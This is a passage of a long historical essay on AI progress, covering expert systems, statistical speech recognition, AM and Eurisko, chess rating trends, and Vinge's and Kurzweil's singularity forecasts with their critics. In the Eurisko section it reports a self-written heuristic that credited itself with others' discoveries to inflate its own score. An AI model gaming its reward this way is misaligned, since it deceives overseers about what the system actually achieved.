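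In late 1979 six experts checked XCON's work on 50 real orders and found 12 mistakes, so at least 38 orders were correct. McDermott corrected the rules after each batch of ten, which improved the results for later batches. DEC started using the program in January 1980. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy and was saving the company an estimated $25 million a year, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*.

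### Why each field needed new rules

MYCIN's builders had kept its medical rules separate from the inference engine, the part of the program that applied them, hoping that others could substitute rules on another subject. Bill van Melle, a Stanford student, tried this in 1974 with the horn circuit of a Pontiac. *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine* reports that fifteen rules from the service manual were enough and that the engine ran them, although the problem was too simple to need most of its machinery for weighing evidence. The attempt also revealed places where the code treated "organism" as a synonym for "cause".

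The researchers turned the engine into a general tool called EMYCIN and used it to build programs such as PUFF, which used 55 rules to interpret lung tests. Only the engine transferred. A sample session in the EMYCIN manual illustrates this limit. The user enters one rule, that a company with a payroll problem and more than 1,000 employees needs a large computer, and then asks about a company with an inventory problem. The program replies that it can draw no conclusion.

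Filling that gap took most of the labour. *Knowledge Engineering* calls this work the bottleneck and describes it as a cycle. An expert suggests a rule, an engineer enters it and reruns old cases to check whether anything has broken, and the two discuss the failures and begin again. Once the old cases come out right, the expert tries new ones until another problem appears. The researchers had assumed that experts could add rules without reading the existing ones, but found that some needed to see similar rules first, and sometimes to understand how the program would use them.

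Expert systems needed continued work after they were built. *Specialized Explanations for Dosage Selection* (1980) notes that MYCIN needed continual updating as medical journals reported new uses and side effects of drugs. XCON had 6,200 rules by 1987, and its engineers were changing about half of them every year, or more than eight a day. Between 1980 and 1987 the number of rules doubled about every 2.3 years. This growth was exponential, but it was growth in the number of rules DEC had to maintain, and the company began rewriting the system in a new language that would make changes easier.

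Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, judged that writing an expert system directly in Lisp, the usual language of AI, suited cases where the knowledge base was small and did not need frequent changes. But much of the knowledge companies wanted to automate was extensive and changed often. The following year the market for the special computers that ran Lisp collapsed, because ordinary workstations had become fast enough and cost less. Cheaper hardware alone would have helped expert systems, but the cost of the rules hurt them. A firm that had paid for one system still had to pay for nearly all the knowledge in the next, so success in one department did little to lower the price of success in another. Many firms let their systems lapse, and for some years researchers avoided the term AI when they applied for funding.

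### Methods that moved between tasks

Speech recognition took another course. In the 1970s Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM stopped trying to write down the rules of language and treated recognition as a problem in probability. Given a recording A, the program looks for the word sequence W that makes this product largest:

P(A | W) × P(W)

P(A | W) is the probability that someone saying W would produce the sounds A, and the program estimates it from transcribed recordings. P(W) is the probability that anyone would say W at all, which the program estimates by counting words in a large body of text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that P(A | W) is 0.003 for "wreck a nice beach" and 0.002 for "recognise speech", but that the second phrase is twenty times as common. The products P(A | W)P(W) are then in the ratio 3 to 40, so the program picks "recognise speech" without any information about what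 the words mean.

At the end of the 1980s the same group applied its speech recognition formula to translation, with a French sentence in place of the recording and an English sentence in place of the words. The program estimated its probabilities from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages. Other researchers extended the method to more language pairs by changing the texts. Expert systems had lacked this kind of transfer, in which the mathematics and much of the know-how carried over and the new work went into collecting examples. The trained systems themselves did not carry over, so one that transcribed English could not transcribe French, let alone translate it.

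It is hard to say how wide a range of conditions even a single system could handle. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) points out that scoring speech recognition under fixed conditions is easier than measuring the range of conditions in which it works, so published scores probably overstate the progress people care about. Grace also found that gains in percentage accuracy across machine learning had shrunk steeply over recent decades, although a percentage point gained above 90 per cent may be worth more to users than one gained at 30 per cent.

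Stanley, the car that won the DARPA Grand Challenge in October 2005, drew on this statistical tradition. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, had offered $2 million for the fastest driverless run over 132 miles of desert. Sebastian Thrun's team at Stanford fitted a Volkswagen with lasers that measured the shape of the ground a short way ahead. The software used a camera to learn the colours of ground that the lasers had found to be flat, then looked for the same colours further off. This let the car drive faster than its lasers' range alone would have allowed. The software kept relearning as the surface changed. Stanley finished in just under seven hours.

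In the first Grand Challenge, nineteen months earlier, no vehicle had covered even eight miles. Five vehicles finished in 2005, so the advance was not limited to one team. But two races over different courses are weak evidence of acceleration, and the teams came to the second knowing how they had failed in the first. The organisers had also supplied the route as a list of coordinates with speed limits, and there was no moving traffic, so a car that could follow the route still could not have made an ordinary trip on public roads.

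### Programs that rewrote their own heuristics

Samuel's checkers program could adjust its weights but could not invent new features for evaluating the board. AM, which Douglas Lenat completed at Stanford in 1976, could invent new concepts. It started with about 100 concepts from elementary set theory and about 250 heuristics, which it used to propose tasks such as finding examples of a concept or generalising one that was too narrow. *Designing a Rule System That Searches for Scientific Discoveries* (Lenat and Harris, 1977) describes how the program keeps an agenda of these tasks and works on the most promising one.

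AM derived the concept of number by generalising the definition of list equality. Two lists are equal if their first items are equal and the rest of each list is equal too. AM dropped the condition on first items, which left a definition that was true of any two lists of the same length. From "same length" it reached number, then addition, multiplication and divisors. Another heuristic directed AM to cases where a function gives unusually small results. This led it to the primes, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, which have exactly two divisors. It then conjectured that every number has a unique set of prime factors, which mathematicians had known for centuries.

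AM's discoveries then dried up. In *EURISKO*, Lenat attributed this to AM's inability to find new heuristics. The ones he had given it were about sets. They still worked fairly well on simple arithmetic, but AM had nothing as good for the new fields it was opening up. *The Nature of Heuristics* calls heuristics "compiled hindsight", which would explain the difficulty, since nobody has hindsight about a new field.

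His remedy was Eurisko, in which heuristics were concepts that the program could examine and change. One heuristic was to make more specialised versions of any heuristic that gave mostly poor results and a few good ones. This rule could apply to itself. No earlier program had come as close to the loop of self-improvement that Good had imagined.

Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a science-fiction war game in which players design a fleet of ships within a fixed budget. It produced an odd fleet of many slow, heavily armoured ships, with which Lenat won the US championship in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and he won again in 1982. Lenat went through the program's ideas each morning and threw out the bad ones, and he gave himself 60 per cent of the credit and Eurisko 40 per cent. The program also worked on computer chip design and came up with some novel devices.

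Eurisko's self-improvement was less reliable. The program gave each heuristic a score for its worth and raised the score of any that had helped to create something valuable. One heuristic that Eurisko had written searched for highly rated discoveries and added its own name to the list of their creators, which raised its score although it had discovered nothing.

Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* gave a deeper reason why adding heuristics to the subjects AM explored was harder than it had seemed. AM produced new concepts by making small changes to short definitions in Lisp. Because Lisp grew out of mathematical logic, a small change to a mathematical definition often yields another sensible one. AM's success had depended on this fit between Lisp and mathematics, which Lenat had provided without noticing. A heuristic written in Lisp is a long piece of code, and a small change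 to it usually yields nonsense. Lenat had to design a new notation in which small changes to heuristics made sense, which the program could not do itself.

Other researchers were harder on AM. Haase, who was rebuilding Eurisko at MIT, recalled in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that AM had seemed to put super-intelligent machines within reach, but "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared". Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued in 1984 that the published description of AM did not match what the program did. Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a success but also a methodological failure, because nobody had done the follow-up experiments that could show why it worked and why it stopped.

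Lenat came to think that such programs advance quickly while they use up the knowledge their makers built in, and then slow down. The pattern resembles a chain reaction below critical mass, which dies out. From 1984 he led Cyc, a project to write out common-sense knowledge by hand, which in effect returned him to the bottleneck that MYCIN's builders had complained of. Other researchers had the same experience with genetic programming, which evolves programs by mutation and selection, and Hall found that it had the same limit.

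### The chess record

No other machine ability has as long and careful a record as chess. Chess programs look ahead through the possible moves and replies, score the positions they reach, and choose the move that leads to the best score the opponent cannot prevent. The combinatorial explosion applies here too. With ten possible moves at each turn, looking six turns ahead means scoring a million positions.

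A shortcut called alpha-beta search removes most of this work without changing the answer. Suppose the program has found that move A leads at worst to an even position. It then finds that move B allows a reply that wins a knight for the opponent. It can reject B without checking the other replies, because the opponent can always choose the one that wins the knight. If the program looks at the best moves first, the number of positions falls roughly to its square root, so the million becomes about 2,000 and the program can look twice as far ahead in the same time. A real chess position offers about 35 moves, and the square root of 35 is close to six. This agrees with David Levy and Monroe Newborn's estimate, which Grace cites, that a program needs six times the speed to look one turn further.

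Chess organisations rate human players on the Elo scale, where only the difference between two ratings matters. A player rated 200 points higher than an opponent can expect to score 76 per cent of the points. Computers played enough games against rated people for researchers to rate the programs on the same scale.

| Source of the ratings | Period | Points gained a year |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues | 1957–2019 | 37.6 |
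| L. Stephen Coles | 1960–1994 | about 40 |
| Swedish Chess Computer Association | 1985–2007 | 50 |

Grace estimates a gain of about fifty points a year over four decades and finds the curve smooth from the 1960s until about 2008. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* likewise describes fairly regular progress from 1951, when Alan Turing published a program that people had to carry out by hand. The lists have flaws, however. The Swedish one shows all of its progress after 2007 in a single jump at the end of 2008, when the association changed its computers at the same time as a much stronger program came out.

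In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 games to 2.5. It examined 200 million positions a second on 480 chess processors and scored them using thousands of features chosen by its designers. The match had such an impact partly because many people still associated chess with general intelligence. According to Chao and Aggarwal, Kurzweil cited it in 2006 along with a Carnegie Mellon machine that had reached a rating of 2,400 in 1988, when the best human players were rated about 2,800. Grace puts the best programs of 1980 at about 2,000. A straight line through these two machine ratings rises by 50 points a year and reaches 2,850 in 1997, so Deep Blue won at roughly the time the earlier trend implied, and the trend had not steepened.

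Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared the ratings of 31 chess programs with their computing power and found that each tenfold increase went with 242 more points. Each gain of 200 points therefore takes 10^(200/242), or about 6.7, times as much computing power. They also found that the computing power used for chess grew by 38 per cent a year. At that rate, each 200-point gain would take about six years if nothing else changed.

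| Rating gain | Computing power | Years at 38% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | × 6.7 | 6 |
| 400 | × 45 | 12 |
| 600 | × 300 | 18 |
| 800 | × 2,000 | 24 |

Exponential growth in computing power produced roughly linear gains in chess, and the same held elsewhere. A tenfold increase in computing power added 246 points in Go and cut the error of a three-day temperature forecast by a third of a degree Fahrenheit. Kurzweil put the growth of computing power and the successes of AI side by side, as if the second would speed up along with the first. But in the results of Thompson and colleagues, steady exponential growth in computing power produced only steady progress in what computers did, so progress is likely to slow if that growth slows.

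The Elo scale might hide acceleration. Grace concedes that progress that slows on one scale is always speeding up on another. When a chess program becomes twice as fast, it examines twice as many positions, but its rating rises by a fixed amount. She suggests that anyone interested in self-improvement should measure output in the same unit as input, which for chess means asking how much extra computing power each year's progress was worth. At 242 points for a tenfold increase in computing power, the average gain of 37.6 points a year equals 43 per cent more computing power a year, a doubling about every two years. On this scale progress was exponential, as Kurzweil said, but the doubling time shows no sign of having shrunk.

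Part of the improvement in computer chess before 1997 also came from spending more on hardware. Thompson and colleagues found that the cost of the machines used for chess rose until the matches between Deep Blue and Kasparov in 1996 and 1997, and then fell.

### Faster machines or better programs

Whether the gains came from hardware or better algorithms matters for the intelligence explosion, because a machine that rewrites its own code can improve its algorithms but has to wait for someone to make faster chips. Hardware seems to account for nearly all of the gain in Thompson and colleagues' figures. Computing power grew by a factor of 10^0.14 a year, and at 242 rating points per tenfold increase, that accounts for 34 of the 37.6 points gained each year. Grace attributes about half of the gain to hardware but warns that the estimates are very noisy.

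The two results conflict less than they appear to. Programs and computers improved over the same years, so comparing ratings with computing power counts gains from better programs as gains from hardware. Thompson and colleagues say their figure implicitly includes the changes in algorithms that programmers needed to make use of faster machines. They defend the causal link by noting that engineers in these fields test directly whether more computing gives better results, and find that it does. These tests show that hardware helps, but not how much of the total improvement it explains.

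Grace looked for cases where the hardware stayed the same. Rybka 4.1 outscored Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006, by about 200 points on equal machines. Levy and Newborn had credited each extra turn of search with 200 points throughout the 1980s. That would leave no gains for better programs to explain, which Grace thinks implausible. In experiments where a program played slower copies of itself, each extra turn of search was worth about 200 points between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000, but the gain shrank above 2,000. Actual ratings kept rising at the old pace, so something other than search depth must have contributed.

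A later test, *benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, compared the 2013 and 2021 versions of the program Stockfish. Giving the old version eight times the computing power, which is what the same money bought eight years later, closed between 30 and 50 per cent of the gap in playing strength. The old version needed about 32 times the power to match the new one. The exact share of the gap closed depends on the set-up, as *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* explains. Programmers tune each program for the machines of its day, so a new program's lead over an old one is smaller on an old computer than on a new one.

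Thompson and colleagues cite an experiment indicating that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 desktop computer. The hardware for beating the world champion was therefore on sale three years before Deep Blue's 1997 match, but the software did not yet exist. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reviews similar studies and finds that algorithms have contributed about as much as hardware in several fields, including game playing. Human programmers made those algorithmic improvements in small steps over decades. Chess therefore shows that better algorithms can be worth as much as faster machines, but it provides no evidence about whether machines could find them.

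The techniques for chess were also of little use in Go, where one move by each player can lead to more than 130,000 positions, compared with 400 in chess. In the Ing challenge, a contest that ran until 2000, the best Go programs played strong teenage players with a head start of extra stones. In one year the head start they needed fell from seventeen stones to thirteen, and in another three years it did not fall. No single program mastered both games until AlphaZero in 2017.

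### When a solved problem stops being AI

AI researchers have long complained that they get no credit for their successes. Larry Tesler, a computer scientist, said around 1970 that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet, and people often attribute to McCarthy the remark that as soon as something works, nobody calls it AI any more. This is now called the AI effect. By 2005 software was sorting handwritten mail, spotting stolen credit cards and planning routes, and few of the people who relied on it thought of it as AI.

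The complaint that solved problems stop being called AI is a good answer to anyone who says that AI has achieved nothing. A critic who counts only what people currently call AI will undercount its successes, perhaps badly. But restoring the forgotten successes to the list does little for the argument for a singularity, because the length of the list was never strong evidence of acceleration. If people reclassified solved problems at much the same rate in every decade, the complaint is also no guide to whether the pace was rising.

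Deep Blue is the hardest case for people who complain that skeptics move the goalposts whenever AI succeeds. After its 1997 victory, many people decided that chess had never needed much intelligence. That can look like moving the goalposts, but it can also be a reasonable response to the result, because researchers in the 1950s had in effect predicted that a machine able to play like a champion would be able to do much else. Deep Blue had the rules of chess built into its processors and could not have played checkers.

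## 1993–2006: how Vinge and Kurzweil argued from trends to a singularity

In 1993, four years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, Vernor Vinge told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He based this on the growth of computer power, not on anything AI programs had done.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge described four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might reach it themselves, or large networks might reach it together with their users. The link between a person and a computer might become so close that the user would count as superhuman. Biologists might also find ways to improve the human brain. The first three routes depend largely on hardware, which had improved along a steady curve for decades. Vinge relied mainly on that trend when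 he wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years.

The curve could at most show when a computer would match the brain's raw computing power, and estimates of that power differed enormously. Vinge reported on a workshop held in August 1992 by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation. Some participants thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Most agreed with Hans Moravec that parity was ten to forty years away. A few suspected that single neurons compute far more than people assumed, in which case the machines might fall short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge also expected many false starts in software, which would delay intelligent machines until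 hardware had substantially overtaken the brain. The date of hardware parity was therefore the earliest that intelligent machines could be expected, and he had no software trend from which to estimate the delay.

Vinge described what failure would look like. If neurons were as powerful as some suspected, or if critics such as the philosopher John Searle were right that computers cannot think, hardware growth would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate increasingly complex design work. In *The Technological Singularity* (2010), Vinge kept the 2005–2030 window and judged the hardware to be on track. That ruled out one kind of failure, but hardware would also have kept improving if every program had stayed narrow.

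Vinge argued for the runaway itself by analogy. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while people test ideas in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. In his view, minds that ran such tests faster still would make the future as different from human history as people are from animals, and they would create their successors "on a still-shorter time scale". Ord's condition for infinite growth at a finite date is that generations get shorter, but Vinge did not estimate how quickly they would.

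By 2010 Vinge regarded the breadth of the research as one of the strongest arguments for a singularity, since so many different projects might lead to one. But having several routes raises the odds only to the extent that they can fail independently. He had by then dropped biology as a route in favour of networks of tiny sensors and processors embedded in everything, so all four routes depended on cheap hardware, and a stall in hardware progress would have slowed them all. In 1993 he had thought it easier to extend people's abilities than to build an intelligent machine from scratch, and had suggested letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments. Narrow AI is more useful for extending people's abilities than for the other routes. A chess program can strengthen a person without becoming general, because the person chooses the task and supplies everything the program lacks.

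### The law of accelerating returns

Vinge relied on one trend and left its cause open. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, proposed a general cause. Each stage of an evolutionary process produces better tools for the next, so the pace of progress grows exponentially. As the process becomes more effective, people put more resources into it, and the rate of exponential growth also rises. Any single method, such as shrinking transistors, follows an S-curve and eventually levels off, but a new method then takes over and growth continues. Kurzweil applied this law to both biology and technology, and treated technology as a continuation of biological evolution.

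Kurzweil's best case was computing. He plotted the speed that $1,000 bought, in constant dollars, for 49 famous calculators and computers of the twentieth century. They covered five methods, from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

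His model has two main quantities: V, the computing power a fixed sum buys, and W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge accumulates at a speed proportional to V. Together these give

dW/dt = c·W

which is ordinary exponential growth. He then let N, the total spending on computing, grow exponentially as well, so that dW/dt = c·N·W. The growth rate c·N now rises exponentially, and the result is a double exponential. (Kurzweil's printed solution raises one power to another, which gives a slower curve, but the equation itself does lead to a double exponential.) The formula he fitted to the machines is

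log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2050 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 8 months |

This is a claim of a rising growth rate in the strict sense, since the doubling time keeps shrinking. The curve belongs to the family that Ord describes as faster than any exponential but finite at every date. No year stands out on it, so any date for a singularity depends on a threshold that somebody chooses. In Kurzweil's model, the growth rate rises only because spending rises. If spending (N) stops growing, the doubling time becomes constant again.

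Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster whom a journal had asked to review Kurzweil's book, attacked the curve in *The Singularity Myth* (2006). He wrote that Kurzweil obtained double exponentials only by dividing performance by price, and that both follow S-curves, whose ratio need not be a double exponential. He also objected to the correlation coefficients that Kurzweil printed on his graphs as a mark of quality. A steep line and a nearly flat one correlate perfectly, although neither describes the other well. Both objections concern how far the curve can be extended, and neither changes the twentieth century's gains, a factor of about 10¹⁴ by Kurzweil's formula.

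### From calculations to a mind

Kurzweil needed an estimate of how much computing a brain does to turn a computing curve into a forecast about intelligence. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. On his curve, $1,000 would buy that much around 2023, and one cent would buy it around 2037. Around 2049, $1,000 would match ten billion brains. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), he reported four further estimates, scaled up from working models of particular brain regions. They fell between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶, and he used the highest figure to be conservative.

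Kurzweil was right that errors of several powers of ten in the estimate of the brain's computing power move the forecast by relatively few years. On the fitted curve, $1,000 buys 10¹⁴ calculations a second in about 2017 and 10¹⁶ in 2023. The most optimistic and most pessimistic groups at the 1992 workshop differed by a factor of about ten million, and raising the estimate of 10¹⁶ by that much would delay the date only to about 2042. But this holds only if the curve continues, so the argument is more vulnerable to a break in the trend than to a wrong brain estimate.

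Kurzweil also said that a machine as fast as a brain would still need "the software of intelligence", and he found the brain itself the most compelling source for it. He expected researchers to scan the brain in ever finer detail and work out the method each region uses. Engineers would then improve the methods and run them on circuits millions of times faster than neurons. He described a network that combined electronic neurons with those of spiny lobsters, and Lloyd Watts's model of part of the human hearing system, which could locate and identify sounds. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) counted models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions, claimed that scanner resolution was doubling every year, and expected effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s.

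Scanners that improve every year yield more data, but people's understanding of the data doesn't necessarily grow at the same rate. According to Chao and Aggarwal, Kurzweil's example in July 2006 was a simulated piece of cerebellum with about 10,000 neurons and 300,000 connections. On his own figures, the brain has a hundred trillion connections, more than 300 million times as many. Closing that gap would take 28 doublings, or until 2034 at one doubling a year. He could answer that nobody needs to copy every connection once the principle of a region is clear. But in a reply to critics that year, he conceded that brain research had not been a major source of intelligent algorithms until very recently. He called his analysis "an existence proof" that the methods would be available within a couple of decades. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, neuroscientists and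 AI researchers objected that nobody had more than the faintest idea of how to reverse-engineer a brain.

Kurzweil used the size of the genome to argue that reverse-engineering the brain is manageable. A full scan of one brain would take up thousands of trillions of bytes, but the instructions for building it have to fit into the genome, which is about a billion bytes long and highly repetitive. In 2001 he put the initial design of the brain at roughly 100 million bytes, about the size of Microsoft Word, and by 2006 he estimated the compressed genome at 30 to 100 million bytes. He concluded that the brain's design is about a billion times simpler than the brain itself.

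The argument is sound as a limit on the information that parents pass on in their genes, but weaker as a measure of the work involved. Lenat's AM had shown that a definition may be short only because it is written in a language that suits it. The genome is written for living cells, whose chemistry does much to turn it into a brain, and software engineers would have to reproduce or replace what that chemistry does. A short program can also be very hard to find, even when its length is known. Kurzweil wrote that a brain's complexity grows more than ten-million-fold as it interacts with the world, so a machine with the right initial design would still have to learn nearly everything.

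### What the narrow successes contribute

Kurzweil used narrow AI successes as evidence that the process was already under way, although the argument from trends did not depend on them. He listed programs that read electrocardiograms, flew and landed aircraft, made credit decisions and controlled automated weapons, and wrote that "once narrow applications" were gradually broadening. He recalled that Kasparov had scorned computer chess in 1992 and lost to a computer five years later. He complained that skeptics would treat whatever machines could not yet do as something only humans could ever do.

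| Premise | Kurzweil's evidence | Support from narrow AI |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar grows ever faster | 49 machines | indirect, through demand |
| A brain does 10¹⁴–10¹⁶ calculations a second | neuron counts, models of regions | none |
| Brain scans will supply the software | scanner resolution, models of regions | little |
| The genome limits the complexity of the design | size of the genome | none |
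| AI is already part of the economy | applications in medicine, finance, aviation | direct |

The first two premises concern only hardware, and together they imply a date when machines match the brain's speed. Narrow AI successes support the first premise indirectly, through Kurzweil's second feedback loop, in which useful products bring in money that pays for the next generation of chips. He noted that the computer industry's revenue had grown from almost nothing in the 1940s to more than a trillion dollars a year. But most of that came from ordinary computing, so the loop would have run at much the same speed if AI had achieved far less.

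Kurzweil's strongest example of transfer was a speech recogniser. His company had spent years training one research computer on thousands of hours of recordings, and any customer could then copy the result in seconds, whereas people cannot copy a skill such as speaking French from one another. This is an advantage of machines over people, but it spreads one ability to many machines without giving any of them a second. The broadening he described came from engineers who combined several kinds of AI in one product. The notes on his 2006 talk also include a remark that the history of AI is the opposite of human maturation, with telling a dog from a cat as the example. If machines master adult work first and a child's abilities last, a growing list of adult tasks is weak evidence of how much is left.

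Kurzweil drew two dates from these trends, 2029 for a machine passing the Turing test and 2045 for the singularity. He expected supercomputers to match the brain by about 2010, personal computers to do so by about 2020, and the software to follow by the mid-2020s. He bet $20,000 on the 2029 date against the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. By 2045, according to his 2001 formula, $1,000 would buy more computing power than a hundred million brains have. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) records that he has kept to both dates, and quotes him as saying that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with machines.

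Kurzweil included Good's feedback loop to answer the objection that technological change must slow down once it becomes too fast for people to follow. He replied that machines would take over the work and "enable the trend to continue". The feedback therefore sustains the trend rather than steepening it. The record of narrow AI before 2006 contains no measurement of this feedback.

### The "Countdown to Singularity" chart

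As evidence that change in general was accelerating, Kurzweil presented a chart early in his book. It plots events from the origin of life to the personal computer, including the first complex cells, the body plans of the Cambrian explosion, mammals, primates, speech, agriculture, writing, printing, the telephone and the computer. The horizontal axis shows the time before the present and the vertical axis shows the time until the next event. Both are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. The points lie close to a straight line. Kurzweil put the gap between the origin of life and the first complex cells at two billion years, and the gap between the personal computer and the World Wide Web at fourteen years.

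Both gaps are about half the distance to the present, since life is roughly four billion years old and the chart stops some thirty years ago. A straight line of this slope means that

gap = c × (years before the present)

with c at about a half. The rate of events is 1/gap, which doubles every time the distance to the present halves and becomes infinite when the distance is zero. In the growth equation dx/dt = kx^p, with x as the rate of events, this is p = 2, the same hyperbola that von Foerster fitted to world population. Kurzweil described the attributes on these charts as growing exponentially, but exponential acceleration would produce a different picture. The gaps would halve every so many years, and the line would bend and flatten towards the present.

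The line on Kurzweil's chart does point to a singularity, but at the zero on the horizontal axis, which is wherever the person drawing the chart puts the present. In *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005), the blogger Kevin Drum accepted Kurzweil's forecast of intelligent machines but thought it was cheating to stop the chart thirty years short of the present. He extended the line to the previous month and found that inventions on the scale of the computer should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Since this implied that the singularity was imminent, he asked why Kurzweil had put it forty years off.

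Kurzweil replied by email that nobody can validly extend a line on such a plot, because its logarithmic time axis counts back from the present and cannot reach into the future. A forecaster can extend a straight line only if the time axis is linear, and even then must show that no limit will flatten it. The chart showed only that change had accelerated in the past.

Kevin Kelly took Drum's point further in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006). He argued that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, it would have put the singularity in 1800, and that charts drawn when radio was invented or the first cities appeared would also have put it in their own time. This is nearly right. Suppose the true milestones fell 12,800, 6,400, 3,200, 1,600, 800, 400 and 200 years before 2000. Seen from 2000, the gap after each milestone is exactly half the distance from that milestone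 to the present. Seen from 1800, the first three gaps are 51 to 53 per cent of that distance, and the last three are 57, 67 and 100 per cent. On a chart covering nine powers of ten, Franklin would have seen a line that was straight except near the end and pointed to a singularity in his own time. He would probably also have added a few recent inventions that looked important in 1800, which would have made the end straighter.

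Kelly extended the objection to ordinary exponential curves. On a linear scale, an exponential looks almost vertical at its right-hand edge, wherever the graph ends. He illustrated this with graphs by Philip Winston, who drew a curve that rose steeply at its end, then extended it ten years at a time. With each extension, the part that had looked steep became flat. Modis made the same criticism of the "knee of the curve", the stage Kurzweil thought technology had reached. By changing the vertical scale, Modis moved the knee of a single exponential from time 70 to time 7.

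Kurzweil agreed that an exponential looks the same everywhere but answered that its consequences change as it grows. In his example, only a few thousand scientists cared when the early internet grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, whereas growth from 10 million to 80 million changed the world. He added that "singularity" referred to the event horizon of a black hole, past which it is hard to see, and had nothing to do with infinity. The internet example is fair, but if the curve has no special point, the case for a transformation in the 2040s depends on showing that machines will reach some critical level of ability then. That depends in turn on the brain estimate and the software.

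Kelly also doubted the loop. He argued that people who can imagine a superior mind may not be able to build one, just as a chimpanzee, though far more intelligent than an ant, cannot make a mind more intelligent than its own. Kurzweil replied that chimpanzees lack technology because they have no workable thumb, while people had already begun to model parts of their own brains.

### Who chose the milestones

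After this exchange, the chart could only be used to show that change had accelerated in the past, and whether it showed that depended on the list of events. Kurzweil chose the events on the first chart himself, but wrote that the straight line did not depend on his choice, because fifteen lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan gave the same trend. Modis had collected those lists and knew their weaknesses.

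Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, combined 302 events from thirteen lists. One was his own, drawn up after he had studied the other twelve. Another came from the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer without dates, which Modis filled in. A third came from a biology professor's class assignment on the internet. Kurzweil then added a list from Modis's next article, which Modis described as an average of the earlier lists. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, counted twelve independent timelines.

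How the lists were made matters more than how many there are. Sagan had mapped the history of the universe onto one calendar year, divided into months at first and seconds at the end. Modis noticed that where events crowded together, Sagan seemed to have chosen them to fill each slot of the calendar in turn. Modis then sorted all 302 events into time slots that are longer the further back they lie, and set their widths so that each slot held one cluster. Because each slot gives one milestone and the slots shrink towards the present, the gaps between milestones shrink automatically. Modis defined a milestone's importance as the change in complexity it brings multiplied by the time until the next one, and assumed that all milestones are equally important. The change in complexity is then inversely proportional to the gap, so any list with shrinking gaps will show growing complexity.

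Modis raised the most damaging possibility himself in 2012, when he played devil's advocate. People remember recent events better than distant ones, and he thought this alone might be enough to explain the pattern. Suppose that, of everything that happened in the last eight million years, people remember one milestone from 8 million years ago, one from 4 million, one from 2 million and one from 1 million. The gaps are 4, 2 and 1 million years. Here are three invented histories that would leave the same memory:

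| True course of events | 8–4 million years ago | 4–2 million | 2–1 million | Remembered gaps (million years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| speeding up | 20 events | 20 | 20 | 4, 2, 1 |
| steady | 40 events | 20 | 10 | 4, 2, 1 |
| slowing down | 80 events | 20 | 5 | 4, 2, 1 |

All three histories give the same three points on the same straight line on Kurzweil's chart. The chart would look this way whether or not change had accelerated, so it is very weak evidence of acceleration. More lists don't help if their compilers all recall the recent past in finer detail. Quantities that nobody selects from memory are better evidence, and the long hyperbolic growth of world population suggests that some of the acceleration was real.

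Modis accepted that change had accelerated but disputed that it would keep accelerating. He argued that no natural growth stays exponential for ever, and that every exponential curve is the early part of an S-curve. In 2002 he fitted both shapes to his milestones and found the S-curve somewhat better, though he later said that the uncertainties were too large to take either fit seriously. The exponential predicted further milestones in about 2008, 2015 and 2018, then at ever shorter intervals. The S-curve predicted the next one around 2033, followed by a slowdown. Kurzweil accepted that every single technology follows an S-curve, but thought that new technologies would keep replacing old ones and that the limits of matter and energy lay centuries away. An S-curve fit can also badly misjudge a ceiling. Modis thought that American internet use had reached its ceiling at 72 per cent of the population,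 but it has since passed 90 per cent.

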